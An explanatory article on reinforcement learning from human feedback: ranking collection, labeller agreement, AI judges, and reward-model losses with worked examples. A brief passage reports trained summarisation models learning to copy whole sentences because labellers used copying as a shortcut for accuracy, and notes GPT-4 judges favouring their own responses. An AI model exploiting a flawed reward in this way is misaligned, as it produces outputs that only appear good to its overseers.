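# Training language models from human rankings of their outputs, and whether this is supervised learning

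## What is being ranked, and what do supervised and reinforcement learning mean?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on people's judgements of their output. Developers typically use it to make a model follow instructions after it has learned to continue text from the internet. People compare several answers to the same prompt, a second neural network learns to predict their choices, and developers then adjust the language model towards answers that the second network scores highly. Researchers first used the technique on simulated robots and Atari games, then on summarising text, and later on general-purpose assistants. Although the method is named after reinforcement learning, parts of it look a lot like supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples. Whether the name fits depends on which part one considers and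 how one defines the two terms.

A small case helps. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the OpenAI paper that introduced the InstructGPT models, give this as a typical prompt: "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Suppose a language model answers it four times. (The answers and the ranking are inventions for illustration.)

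- A: five one-line ideas, all generic, such as taking a holiday.
- B: three ideas, then nothing.
- C: five ideas, each with a small first step for this week.
- D: four paragraphs on why people tire of their work, and no list.

A person reads all four answers and orders them from best to worst: C, A, B, D. Each complete answer is called a response, and the ordering is a ranking of K = 4 responses. With K = 2, it would be a pairwise comparison. The person has not written a good answer or said how much better C is than A. The ranking also doesn't show whether any of the responses is good, because one would come first even if all four were poor.

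### The probability of a response

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again, until it draws a token that marks the end of the response. Because the draws are random, the same prompt can yield both C and D.

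The probability of a whole response y, made of tokens y₁ to yₙ, to a prompt x is the product of the probabilities at each step:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

The symbol π stands for the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps situations to actions. Here the policy is the language model, treated as a probability distribution over responses. If a three-token response has step probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, its probability is the product of these, 0.09. Real responses are much longer, and a 200-token response with a probability of 0.5 at every step has a total probability of about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Logarithms make such small numbers manageable by turning the product into a sum.

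Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) takes a target response, often one that a person wrote, and makes it more probable. With y as the target, the loss, meaning the quantity that training reduces, is

loss = −log π(y | x) = −[log π(y₁ | x) + log π(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

averaged over a dataset of prompts and targets. In natural logarithms the three-token response costs 0.69 + 1.61 + 0.11 = 2.41, and most of that comes from the middle token, to which the model gave the lowest probability. Each position is a classification problem: the vocabulary supplies the classes, and the token that the person actually wrote is the correct one.

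A ranking cannot be used directly in this loss, because the loss requires a single target and the ranking is an ordering of four candidates. One could train on C alone, but that would discard the information that B was ranked above D.

### The pipeline and its three signals

Ouyang and colleagues dealt with this in three stages, starting from OpenAI's GPT-3 model. First, they hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good responses, and used supervised learning to fine-tune GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Second, they collected rankings of model outputs for about 33,000 prompts and used them to train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score. Third, the policy generated responses to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm called proximal policy optimisation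 (PPO) adjusted the policy to raise the scores. The last two stages can be repeated with new rankings of the latest policy's outputs, though in practice most of the comparisons came from the supervised policies. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call the first stage supervised learning and the third reinforcement learning, but call the second only reward model training.

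The human label and the reward model's score are different signals in this pipeline, but they are easy to confuse. The label here is the ordering C, A, B, D. The score is a number for each response, perhaps 2.1 for C and −0.4 for D (again invented numbers). The reward model can score responses that no person has read, and it has to in the last stage, because the 31,000 prompts used there have no human labels.

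The third signal is the update weight, which sets how strongly a training step pushes a response's probability up or down. In its simplest form, a step moves the model's parameters in the direction

weight × ∇ log π(y | x)

where ∇ log π(y | x), the gradient, is the direction that raises the log-probability of y fastest. In supervised fine-tuning the weight is 1 for every target. In the policy gradient methods of reinforcement learning it depends on the reward and can be negative, in which case the step makes the response less likely. So the label comes from a person, the score from a network, and the weight from the training algorithm, and a verdict on one of them need not hold for the others.

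### Feedback that instructs and feedback that evaluates

*Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the usual reference for the two terms. The textbook defines supervised learning as learning from labelled examples provided by a knowledgeable external supervisor, where each label specifies the correct action for a situation. In reinforcement learning, the learner is not told which action to take and has to try actions to find out which bring the most numerical reward.

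Purely instructive feedback gives the correct action, regardless of what the learner did. Purely evaluative feedback rates the chosen action without indicating whether a better one existed. A contractor's demonstration for the career prompt is instructive because its text does not depend on what GPT-3 would have written. The ranking depends on which four responses the model produced, and it does not show what a better fifth response would look like. It is therefore closer to evaluative feedback, though it compares each response with three alternatives instead of giving it an absolute grade.

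Whether a ranking contains the correct answer depends on the learner's task. A language model has to write a response, and "C beat A" doesn't specify a correct one. But if a network has to predict which of A and C the person prefers, the ranking gives the correct answer, C.

Describing a system in terms of rewards doesn't reliably indicate whether it uses reinforcement learning or supervised learning. Sutton and Barto recount that the neural network pioneers Rosenblatt and Widrow and Hoff used the language of reward and punishment around 1960, though their systems were supervised learners. In 1973 Widrow, Gupta and Maitra modified one of those learning rules to work from success and failure signals, and called the result learning with a critic instead of a teacher. Sutton and Barto also warn that "reinforcement learning" names a problem, a family of methods and a research field, and they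 blame many confusions on mixing up the problem with the methods. This distinction matters for RLHF because a method borrowed from supervised learning may work on a reinforcement learning problem. The title of a blog post by Eysenbach, Kumar and Gupta (2020), *Reinforcement learning is supervised learning on optimized data*, places the difference in the data instead.

### Can one kind of learning be turned into the other?

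Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning* (2004), put the contrast more formally. In their supervised setting, inputs x come from a fixed probability distribution, some source assigns each input an output y, and the goal is to predict y for new inputs from the same distribution. The source may be noisy, and their example is a human judge who makes occasional errors. Disagreement among the people who rank responses would therefore not by itself disqualify their rankings as supervised data.

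Their simplest reinforcement learning problem has an unknown reward function R. The learner picks a point x, observes R(x), and looks for the x with the highest reward. They compare it to walking around with a mobile phone to find good reception. The signal bar shows how good the reception is where you are, but not where to go. Unlike in the supervised case, the learner chooses the points, and it tries to find the maximum instead of predicting accurately everywhere.

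Barto and Dietterich point out that any supervised task can be converted into a reinforcement learning task by treating smaller losses as larger rewards, though it is not clear why anyone would want to, since the resulting problem is harder. The reverse conversion does not work in general. One can fit a function h to observed pairs of x and its reward R(x) and then search for h's peak, but h only needs to peak in the right place and can be inaccurate nearly everywhere else. One variant requires h to put any two training points in the same order as their rewards. Barto and Dietterich say that such problems are "not equivalent to supervised learning problems".

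This nearly describes a reward model, which also learns from an order. Their reason, though, concerns what h is used for. Judging a reward model by how well it predicts people's choices is different from judging it by the quality of the responses it scores highest.

A program that learns to make a sequence of decisions from a perfect teacher can still face situations the teacher never demonstrated. Barto and Dietterich imagine a program that learns to steer from recordings of a good driver. The recordings never show the car with two wheels off the road, so after one small mistake the program is in a situation it was not trained for. Supervised fine-tuning has the same mismatch between training and use. During training, each token follows a prefix that a person wrote, while in use each token follows whatever the model has produced so far, including its mistakes.

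The standards bodies define supervised learning less strictly. ISO/IEC 22989, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), treats supervised and reinforcement learning under separate headings. It defines a label as a "target variable assigned to a sample" and notes that "ground truth" need not match the real-world value of that variable. It also lists ranking as a task, next to classification and regression. ISO's plain-language page *Machine learning (ML)* describes supervised learning as learning based on labelled training datasets. A file of prompts, each with four responses and a person's ordering of them, would seem to fit that description, whether or not any of the responses was correct.

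### The contextual bandit

Reinforcement learning covers problems that last a single step, as well as problems like chess or robot control, where one action leads to the next situation. One single-step problem is the k-armed bandit, named after the slot machine. A learner repeatedly picks one of k levers, each of which pays out at random around its own average, and tries to collect as much as possible.

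Sutton and Barto simulated 2,000 such problems with ten levers and 1,000 pulls each. A learner that always pulled the lever with the best record so far settled at about 1 unit of reward per pull, when about 1.55 was possible, and found the best lever in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, the best lever had given low rewards in its first few pulls, and the learner never went back to it. A learner that pulled a random lever 10% of the time usually found the best one. Evaluative feedback creates this need to explore, which would disappear if someone told the learner which lever was best.

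If the machine changes its payouts from one pull to the next, and changes the colour of its display to match, the learner can work out a policy, such as pulling lever 1 on red and lever 2 on green. This problem is called a contextual bandit. Sutton and Barto place it between the plain bandit and the full reinforcement learning problem because each choice affects only the immediate reward, not which colour comes next.

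The last stage of the pipeline fits this description if we treat the prompt as the colour, a whole response as the lever and the score as the payout. The next prompt comes from the dataset regardless of what the model wrote. The aim is to maximise the average score r(x, y), with prompts x from the dataset and responses y drawn from π(y | x). This average is taken over the policy's own responses, so every update changes what the policy will learn from next, whereas supervised fine-tuning averages over responses that stay the same throughout training.

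One can also describe the same stage token by token. The situation is then the prompt plus the tokens so far, each new token changes it, and the reward arrives only at the end, as in chess. This description makes the stage a sequential problem with delayed reward instead of a one-step bandit. The two descriptions still assign every response the same score and the same probability, since a response's probability is the product of its token probabilities.

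### Four tests

These definitions lead to four questions about any training procedure. All four have opposite answers for two clear cases, supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and a contextual bandit learned by trial and error.

| Test | Fine-tuning on demonstrations | Contextual bandit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feedback name a correct output? | Yes | No, it grades the output tried |
| Who produces the training examples? | People | The learner |
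| Is the dataset fixed? | Yes | No, it shifts with the policy |
| Is the aim to match labels or to maximise reward? | Match labels | Maximise reward |

The definitions weight these tests differently. In their chapter on bandits, Sutton and Barto call evaluative feedback the most important feature distinguishing reinforcement learning, which favours the test of whether the feedback specifies a correct output. In their opening chapter, however, they call trial-and-error search and delayed reward the two most important features, and a contextual bandit has no delayed reward. Barto and Dietterich put most weight on who chooses the examples and on the aim. A lecture slide from Tel Aviv University, *Contrast with Supervised Learning*, distinguishes the two by their data, since supervised learning has a fixed distribution of examples, while in reinforcement learning the distribution depends on the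 policy.

Usage has shifted within AI alignment too. In *Reinforcement learning and linguistic convention*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the writer had been calling all learning from concrete feedback "supervised", including learning from a game score, but decided that this was probably a mistake. The writer switched to "reinforcement learning" because of Sutton and Barto's phrase about maximising a numerical reward, which defines the term by its aim. Barto and Dietterich admit that researchers "do not thoroughly agree on these issues", and doubt that definitive definitions would be of much use.

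The weighting of the criteria matters only when they conflict. In active learning, the learner influences which examples it trains on, but the labels still name correct outputs, and researchers generally count it as supervised. A harder case is training a policy to get high grades using only a fixed file of old responses with numerical grades, without sampling new ones. The feedback evaluates responses and the aim is to maximize reward, so Sutton and Barto's bandit chapter supports calling this reinforcement learning. But it is supervised by the slide's criterion, because the examples never change.

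## How are human rankings collected, and how far do people agree?

Contractors usually do the ranking, working through a web page. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first showed labellers the prompt with a single response. Labellers rated the response from 1 (worst) to 7 (best) and answered yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it gave harmful advice. After doing this for every response to the prompt, they saw all the responses together and ranked them. They could give responses of similar quality the same rank.

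Which output labellers ranked best depended on their instructions. OpenAI told them to prioritise helpfulness to the user when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. It also chose labellers partly by how well their rankings matched those of its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% agreement.

### From video clips to ranked lists

The format for collecting human rankings has changed several times. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the program's behaviour. They could pick the better clip, call the two equal, or say that they couldn't compare them. Judgements took three to five seconds on average, and each experiment needed between 30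 minutes and five hours of human time.

Text takes longer to judge because someone has to read it. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers to pick the best of four responses, which spread the time spent reading the prompt over more options. Picking C from the four answers to the career prompt would give three comparisons (C over A, C over B and C over D) but would not show how A, B and D rank against each other.

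Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, went back to comparing pairs, this time of Reddit post summaries. Before reading the post, labellers wrote down what they took each summary to mean, because someone who has already read the post may not notice that a summary is ambiguous. They then rated their confidence that one summary was better than the other on a 9-point scale.

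InstructGPT's labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt. A ranking of K responses gives K(K − 1)/2 pairwise comparisons, or 6 for K = 4 and 36 for K = 9. Collecting those 36 comparisons separately would mean reading the prompt 36 times and a response 72 times. To rank the nine responses, a labeller reads the prompt and each response once, though sorting them takes some effort too. The 36 comparisons are strongly correlated, which Ouyang and colleagues had to allow for when training the reward model.

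Later projects mostly returned to pairs. One reason is that people began to judge conversations, where the next message depends on the previous answer. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers chatted with Anthropic's models. At each turn they saw two responses and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. According to Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on RLHF that covers practice up to 2026, the most common format is a relative scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better".

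### Ties, strengths and ratings

Researchers have treated near-equal responses in different ways. Christiano and colleagues counted "equal" as half a vote for each clip and discarded pairs that people couldn't compare. Ouyang and colleagues encouraged ties but dropped the tied pairs before training. Bai and colleagues asked how strong each preference was, discarded the weakest, and weighted the rest equally. Stiennon and colleagues found that low-confidence labels were less useful for training their reward model than confident ones, but that keeping them was still better than discarding them.

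Unlike a ranking, a numerical rating can show whether the best response was any good. Ziegler and colleagues tried ratings from 1 to 10 but gave them up. Good labellers often used the scale differently, so one person's 6 was another's 8. When most scores were 7s and 8s, a careless worker could pass the quality checks with a simple strategy. Scores also drifted during training, as the policy improved and labellers got used to better responses.

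Wang, Bukharin and colleagues at Nvidia (2025) later compared the two formats on the same responses in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators rated each of two responses on five-point scales, then chose between six strengths of preference, from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". They could reject both responses as invalid but could not declare a tie. Their preferences correlated closely (0.90) with the difference in helpfulness ratings. But among pairs with equal helpfulness ratings, annotators still consistently preferred one response 45.5% of the time, so the five-point ratings missed some distinctions that annotators made.

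Reward models trained on ratings and on preferences performed about equally well. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, the best model trained on ratings scored 93.0 and the best one trained from scratch on preferences scored 92.7. The latter used the strength of each preference, and a model that learned only which response won scored 91.5. Training on ratings first and then preferences gave 93.7, so the two formats seem to carry partly different information. These gaps are small, though, and Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) argued in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, a follow-up from Nvidia, that RewardBench had become too easy and too flawed to separate the best reward models.

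### How often do people agree?

Raw agreement rates are hard to compare because guessing gives 25% agreement with four options and 50% with two. The last column of the table corrects for this with (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement.

| Study and task | Who was compared | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, best of four Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 46% | 25% | 0.28 |
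| | Labeller and researcher | 38% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Two researchers | 61% | 25% | 0.48 |
| Stiennon and colleagues, pairs of Reddit summaries | Two labellers | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| | Labeller and researcher | 77% | 50% | 0.54 |
| | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| Bai and colleagues, pairs of chat responses | Labeller and researcher | 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
| Ouyang and colleagues, rankings of four to nine | Two labellers | 73% | 50% | 0.45 |

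(The last row assumes that Ouyang and colleagues counted pair by pair, as their own comparison with the summarisation study implies.)

Ziegler and colleagues sampled 100 queries that five labellers had each answered, and two of the researchers answered them too. Stiennon and colleagues left out pairs on which either person was indifferent, which probably raises their agreement rates a little. Their figures for researchers come from pairs of summaries by a single model. Over the whole training set, they estimated that labellers and researchers agreed 73% of the time.

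After correcting for chance, the researchers agreed with each other about equally well on Reddit summaries in both studies, but the labellers improved. Stiennon and colleagues gave new labellers paid training with immediate feedback, answered their questions in a shared chat room, and fired the lowest performers. The summaries came from different models, so the comparison is imperfect, but better training is the most likely explanation for most of the change.

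Bai and colleagues instead selected crowdworkers by the quality of their writing and let them apply their own ideas of what was helpful, and the resulting agreement was low. But screening labellers for agreement doesn't guarantee higher agreement. InstructGPT's second group of labellers, who took no screening test and produced no training data, agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group.

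Agreement also depends on how difficult the comparison is. In the summarisation study, it ranged from about 65%, when the least proficient labellers compared two summaries by the same highly trained policy, to about 85%, when the most proficient compared a model's summary with a human-written one. When the researchers discussed the comparisons with each other, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of that agreement may be conformity, but it suggests that much of the disagreement came from details one person had missed or criteria nobody had settled, and less from fixed differences in taste.

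Published agreement figures can also be calculated after the data has been filtered. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues measured agreement with weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. It was 0.489 for the raw preferences. They then kept only the three most similar judgements of each pair and removed pairs where even those three were far apart, which raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs whose average was zero raised it to 0.878. Wang, Zeng and colleagues report 0.890 for the later dataset after similar filtering, so that figure is a poor guide to how often two annotators would agree on a new pair.

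### How accurate can a reward model be?

The highest accuracy that a reward model can reach is usually above the rate at which labellers agree with each other. Suppose that 80% of labellers would prefer C to A. A reward model that predicts C will match a randomly chosen labeller 80% of the time, and no other prediction does better. Two randomly chosen labellers will agree only 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time, because either of them may be in the minority.

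In general, let q be the share of labellers on the majority side of a given pair. The ceiling is the average of q over all pairs, while the agreement rate, a, is the average of q² + (1 − q)². It follows that

a ≤ ceiling ≤ (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

The ceiling equals *a* if labellers are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on all the others. It reaches the upper limit if they split in the same proportion on every pair. For InstructGPT's agreement rate of 72.6%, the ceiling is between 72.6% and 83.6%.

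Ouyang and colleagues divided their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four of them and tested on the fifth. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers they had trained on with 72.4% accuracy and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. One labeller predicts another roughly as well, and accuracy on the training labellers could improve by anywhere from almost nothing to about 11 points. On news articles, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model matched labellers 66.5% of the time, about as often as labellers matched each other (66.9%).

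Collecting several labels per pair gives a less noisy training target. In the summarisation study, the majority verdict of three labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, up from 72% for a single labeller. The team still usually collected one label per pair, because it could then label more pairs for the same money. Christiano and colleagues built noise into the reward model by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, which capped the predicted probability of either choice at 95%.

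A reward model's average accuracy also depends on how many close calls the test contains. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on its chat models of that name, reports that the reward model for helpfulness was right on 80.7% of the pairs where the labeller had called one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better" or "unsure". Its overall accuracy was 63.2%, and would have been higher on a test with fewer close calls.

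All these ceilings concern how well a model can match the labellers. Labellers can share the same mistakes, so a reward model could predict their choices perfectly and still reward the wrong responses. Bai and colleagues noticed that crowdworkers often preferred responses containing web addresses that didn't work. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, some labellers quickly judged a summary's accuracy by checking whether it copied the original text, and the trained models ended up copying whole sentences.

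### Whose responses, and who judges them now

A reward model is most reliable on text like the text it was trained on, but the policy's responses change during training. To test whether this matters, Ziegler and colleagues compared a policy trained using fresh labels collected throughout training with one trained using only labels of the original model's responses. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the policy trained with fresh labels 71% of the time. On simpler tasks, such as continuing a story in a cheerful tone, fresh labels made no clear difference.

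Developers of chat models have mostly kept collecting rankings as their models changed. In the last phase of its project, Anthropic gave its crowdworkers new models to talk to roughly every week. Meta gathered more than a million comparisons for Llama 2 in successive batches, using the latest version of the model each time. For Llama 3, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta also trained separate versions specialised in code and in languages other than English, and used their responses for annotation in those areas. In such projects the dataset changes as the model does, although each batch is fixed once people have labelled it.

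In 2026, Lambert still lists cost and the need for recent responses as the two main challenges, though "recent" loosely means from the same family of models. A typical contract runs for six weeks with weekly deliveries, and a small one costs about $500,000. Public datasets can't track a particular model in this way as it is trained. The 40,000 pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference, for example, come from 17 different models.

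The cost of human rankings is a strong reason to replace the people who make them. One replacement is an AI judge, a language model that a developer prompts to compare or grade responses. By late 2023, two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 in place of human annotators, and *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, lists another with about a million AI-made preferences. For mathematics and some kinds of instruction, a developer may not need a judge, because a program can check which response is correct.

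*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) offers some evidence for AI judges, though from scores rather than rankings. 468 crowdworkers scored 900 assistant responses, with about five people per response. OpenAI's o3 model agreed more closely with the average human score than individual crowdworkers did with the average of the others (0.583 against 0.320, where 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers also looked at cases where o3 and the crowdworkers differed, and tended to side with o3.

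AI judges are biased too. Wang, Zeng and colleagues point out that GPT-4 prefers its own responses and those of models trained to resemble it. The order of the responses also affects both human and AI judges. Human annotators in HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second response by about 5 percentage points, while the paper cites position biases of 25% to 75% for GPT-4 and Claude models in 2023. Newer AI judges may be less biased in both ways. When Meta had earlier versions of Llama 3 grade code for fine-tuning and kept only the examples with perfect marks, performance on benchmarks fell at first, mainly because the filter had removed too many hard prompts.

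The leading companies have not made public how far AI judges have replaced people. Wang, Zeng and colleagues, who barred their own annotators from using language models, noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to annotate data. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model instead of human data, but that the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models is unknown.

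## How does a ranking train a reward model?

A reward model gives each response a numerical score, but the rankings used to train it contain only the order of the responses, with no target scores. A formula uses the model's scores to calculate the probability that a labeller would produce a particular ranking. Training adjusts the model to make the rankings that labellers gave more probable.

Suppose a labeller ranks four responses to a new prompt in the order A, B, C, D, and a partly trained reward model scores them 2, 1, 0 and −1. The scores are already in the right order, but training on this ranking would still change them because the formula gives the ranking a probability of only about 31%.

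### From a language model to a score

As a language model processes a text, its last layer produces a list of numbers at each token, called the hidden state. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, put its length at 4,096 numbers for the 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3. Normally an output layer turns the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and these become the next-token probabilities. To make a reward model, developers remove that layer and attach one that returns a single number:

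r(x, y) = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₘhₘ

Here h₁ to hₘ are the entries of the hidden state and w₁ to wₘ are weights that the network learns. For example, if the hidden state is (0.5, −1, 2) and the weights are (1, 0.5, 1), the score is 0.5 − 0.5 + 2 = 2.

The reward model takes the prompt and the response as one text, and the new layer usually reads the hidden state at the last token. These models process text from left to right, so only the last hidden state can reflect the whole response. The reward model reads the text once and returns the score without generating any text.

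Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as the most common design. The new layer adds only about 4,000 weights to LLaMA's 7 billion, but training normally adjusts the whole network.

A reward model can start from a language model at any of several stages of training. Ouyang and colleagues describe starting from a supervised fine-tuned model, but their final reward model started from a GPT-3 that they had fine-tuned on public datasets such as question answering. They attribute this mostly to "historical reasons" and found that the other starting points worked about as well. The reward model had 6 billion parameters, even when the policy had 175 billion. Larger reward models could reach a lower loss on held-out data, but their training was less stable and needed far more computing power.

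### The probability that one response beats another

In 1952 the statisticians Bradley and Terry described a model of paired comparisons that also underlies the Elo ratings of chess players. Each competitor has a positive strength s, and i beats j with probability

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

A player three times as strong as the opponent therefore wins 75% of the time. A reward model's score can be negative, so it can't serve as a strength directly, but its exponential can, because exp(r) is always positive. For B and C this gives

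P(B beats C) = exp(r_B) / (exp(r_B) + exp(r_C))

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_B) leaves only the difference between the scores:

P(B beats C) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_B − r_C))) = σ(r_B − r_C)

The symbol σ stands for the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If B scores 1 and C scores 0, the probability that B is preferred to C is 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.731. The odds are therefore 2.718 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 2.718 is 1, so the difference between the scores equals the log-odds. If 73.1% of labellers prefer B to C, a difference of 1 fits their choices best.

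To fit the network, developers use maximum likelihood, which means looking for the parameters that make the observed choices most probable. As in supervised fine-tuning, the loss is a negative log-probability. For a single comparison with winner w and loser l, it is

loss = −log σ(r_w − r_l)

If the labeller chose B over C, the loss is −log 0.731 = 0.313. If the labeller chose C, it is −log 0.269 = 1.313.

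As Lambert's textbook points out, maximising the average log-probability of people's choices is a different goal from maximising their average probability. The logarithm penalises confident mistakes much more heavily. If a model gives the actual choice a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.5, the probability falls by 0.49, but the loss, which is the negative log-probability, rises from 0.69 to 4.61.

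The ranking A, B, C, D contains six comparisons:

| Comparisons | Score difference | Probability of each | Loss of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B, B over C, C over D | 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| A over C, B over D | 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 |
| A over D | 3 | 0.953 | 0.049 |

The six losses sum to 1.242, an average of 0.207 per comparison.

If the hidden states stayed fixed and only the weights w₁ to wₘ changed, the score difference would be a weighted sum of the differences between two hidden states, and fitting it would be ordinary logistic regression, as Liu and colleagues show. The problem is harder because training also changes the rest of the network, and therefore the hidden states that serve as features.

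### A ranking as repeated choice

The Plackett–Luce model extends this to rankings of any length. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The labeller picks the best of the four responses, then the best of the remaining three, then the better of the last two. At each step, the probability of picking a response is its strength divided by the total strength of the responses that remain. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) compares the process to drawing coloured balls from an urn without putting them back.

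The strengths of A, B, C and D are 7.389, 2.718, 1 and 0.368, which gives these factors:

- A first, from all four: 7.389 / 11.475 = 0.644
- B next, from B, C and D: 2.718 / 4.086 = 0.665
- C next, from C and D: 1 / 1.368 = 0.731
- D last, with no alternative: 1

Their product, 0.313, is the probability of the whole ranking. That may look low for a model with the right order, but four responses have 24 possible orders, and a model that gave all four the same score would put only 0.042 on each. The loss is −log 0.313 = 1.161. (The loss for B over C is also 0.313, but that is a coincidence.)

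In general, for responses numbered from best to worst,

P(1, 2, …, K) = the product over i = 1 to K of exp(rᵢ) / (exp(rᵢ) + exp(rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K))

and the loss is the negative logarithm of this product:

loss = the sum over i = 1 to K − 1 of log(exp(rᵢ) + exp(rᵢ₊₁) + … + exp(r_K)) − rᵢ

The sum stops at K − 1 because the last choice has a probability of 1 and costs nothing.

With K = 2, only the first choice is left, and its probability is given by the Bradley–Terry formula, exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). The choice between C and D in the example also follows this formula, so its probability of 0.731 matches the table of pairs. If a labeller picked only the best of four, as in Ziegler and colleagues' study, the loss would be the first term alone, 0.440.

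Labellers don't have to work in this order for the formula to apply. *Steered Not Stirred* (Sargood, Gallup et al., 2026), a paper on combining several reward signals, gives an equivalent method, which is to add independent random noise to each score and then sort the results. If the noise follows the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, each order has exactly its Plackett–Luce probability. This resembles a labeller who slightly misjudges the quality of each response and ranks the responses by those judgements.

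ICLR Blogposts' *RLHF without RL* omits the minus sign from the ranking loss, so minimising the loss as printed would make the preferred responses less probable. Its first version of the pairwise loss also lacks the minus sign, but the correct version follows directly.

Another problem with the post's ranking loss is that every denominator includes all the responses, not just the remaining ones. With the minus sign restored, the terms for the example's four positions add up to 0.440 + 1.440 + 2.440 + 3.440 = 7.761. The reverse ranking D, C, B, A would give the same four terms, and so the same total. Training on this loss would push all the scores towards being equal, whatever the ranking. The order matters in the Plackett–Luce loss only because each response drops out of the denominator once the labeller has picked it.

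### Splitting the ranking into pairs

Ouyang and colleagues did not use the Plackett–Luce loss for InstructGPT. They split each ranking into its K(K − 1)/2 pairs and averaged the Bradley–Terry losses:

loss = −(1 / (K(K − 1)/2)) × the sum over all pairs of log σ(r_w − r_l)

In the example, this loss is 0.207, the average calculated earlier. It is not comparable with the Plackett–Luce loss of 1.161, because it is an average per pair and the Plackett–Luce loss is for a whole ranking. The six pairwise losses add up to 1.242, which still differs slightly from 1.161 because the two methods make different assumptions about how the comparisons relate to one another.

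*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) describes the split version as a product of marginals. Under Plackett–Luce, B ranks above C with probability 0.731 whatever the scores of A and D are, so each pairwise probability is correct by itself. Multiplying the six together, however, treats the comparisons as independent. Six independent comparisons have 64 possible outcomes, but only 24 of these are rankings. The split loss assigns some probability to the other 40, which no ranking can produce because each contains a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A.

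Zhu and colleagues prove that the pairwise method still approaches the true score differences as the data grows, provided that people's rankings follow Plackett–Luce, the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the data covers the relevant features. Which loss makes better use of the same rankings is a separate, partly empirical question.

Both losses train the same kind of network, and developers can use the resulting scores in the same way. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) takes reward models trained only on pairs and puts their scores into the Plackett–Luce formula, to check how well the probabilities fit a benchmark with four candidate responses per prompt. Some developers train on whole rankings. Lambert's textbook gives the early Starling chat models as an example. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) also fits a simple linear reward to rankings, using features from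 a written rubric instead of a language model's hidden state.

### Which scores move

The derivative of the loss shows how each comparison changes the scores. Let p = σ(r_w − r_l) be the probability that the model gives to the labeller's choice. Differentiating −log σ(r_w − r_l) gives

- with respect to the winner's score: −(1 − p)
- with respect to the loser's score: 1 − p

Training moves against the derivative, so it pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down by equal amounts. For B over C, p is 0.731 and the push is 0.269 in each direction. For A over D, p is 0.953 and the push is 0.047. The label determines which score goes up, and the push gets smaller as the current scores come closer to predicting the label.

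If the labeller had instead ranked the responses A, C, B, D, the comparison between B and C would favour C, to which the model gives a probability of only 0.269. Training would move C's score up and B's down with a push of 0.731, almost three times as large as before. The table shows the total push on each score for both rankings and both losses. The pairwise rows are sums over the six pairs, so dividing them by six gives the values for InstructGPT's averaged loss.

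| Loss | Label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | A, B, C, D | +0.436 | +0.119 | −0.119 | −0.436 |
| Pairwise | A, C, B, D | +0.436 | −0.881 | +0.881 | −0.436 |
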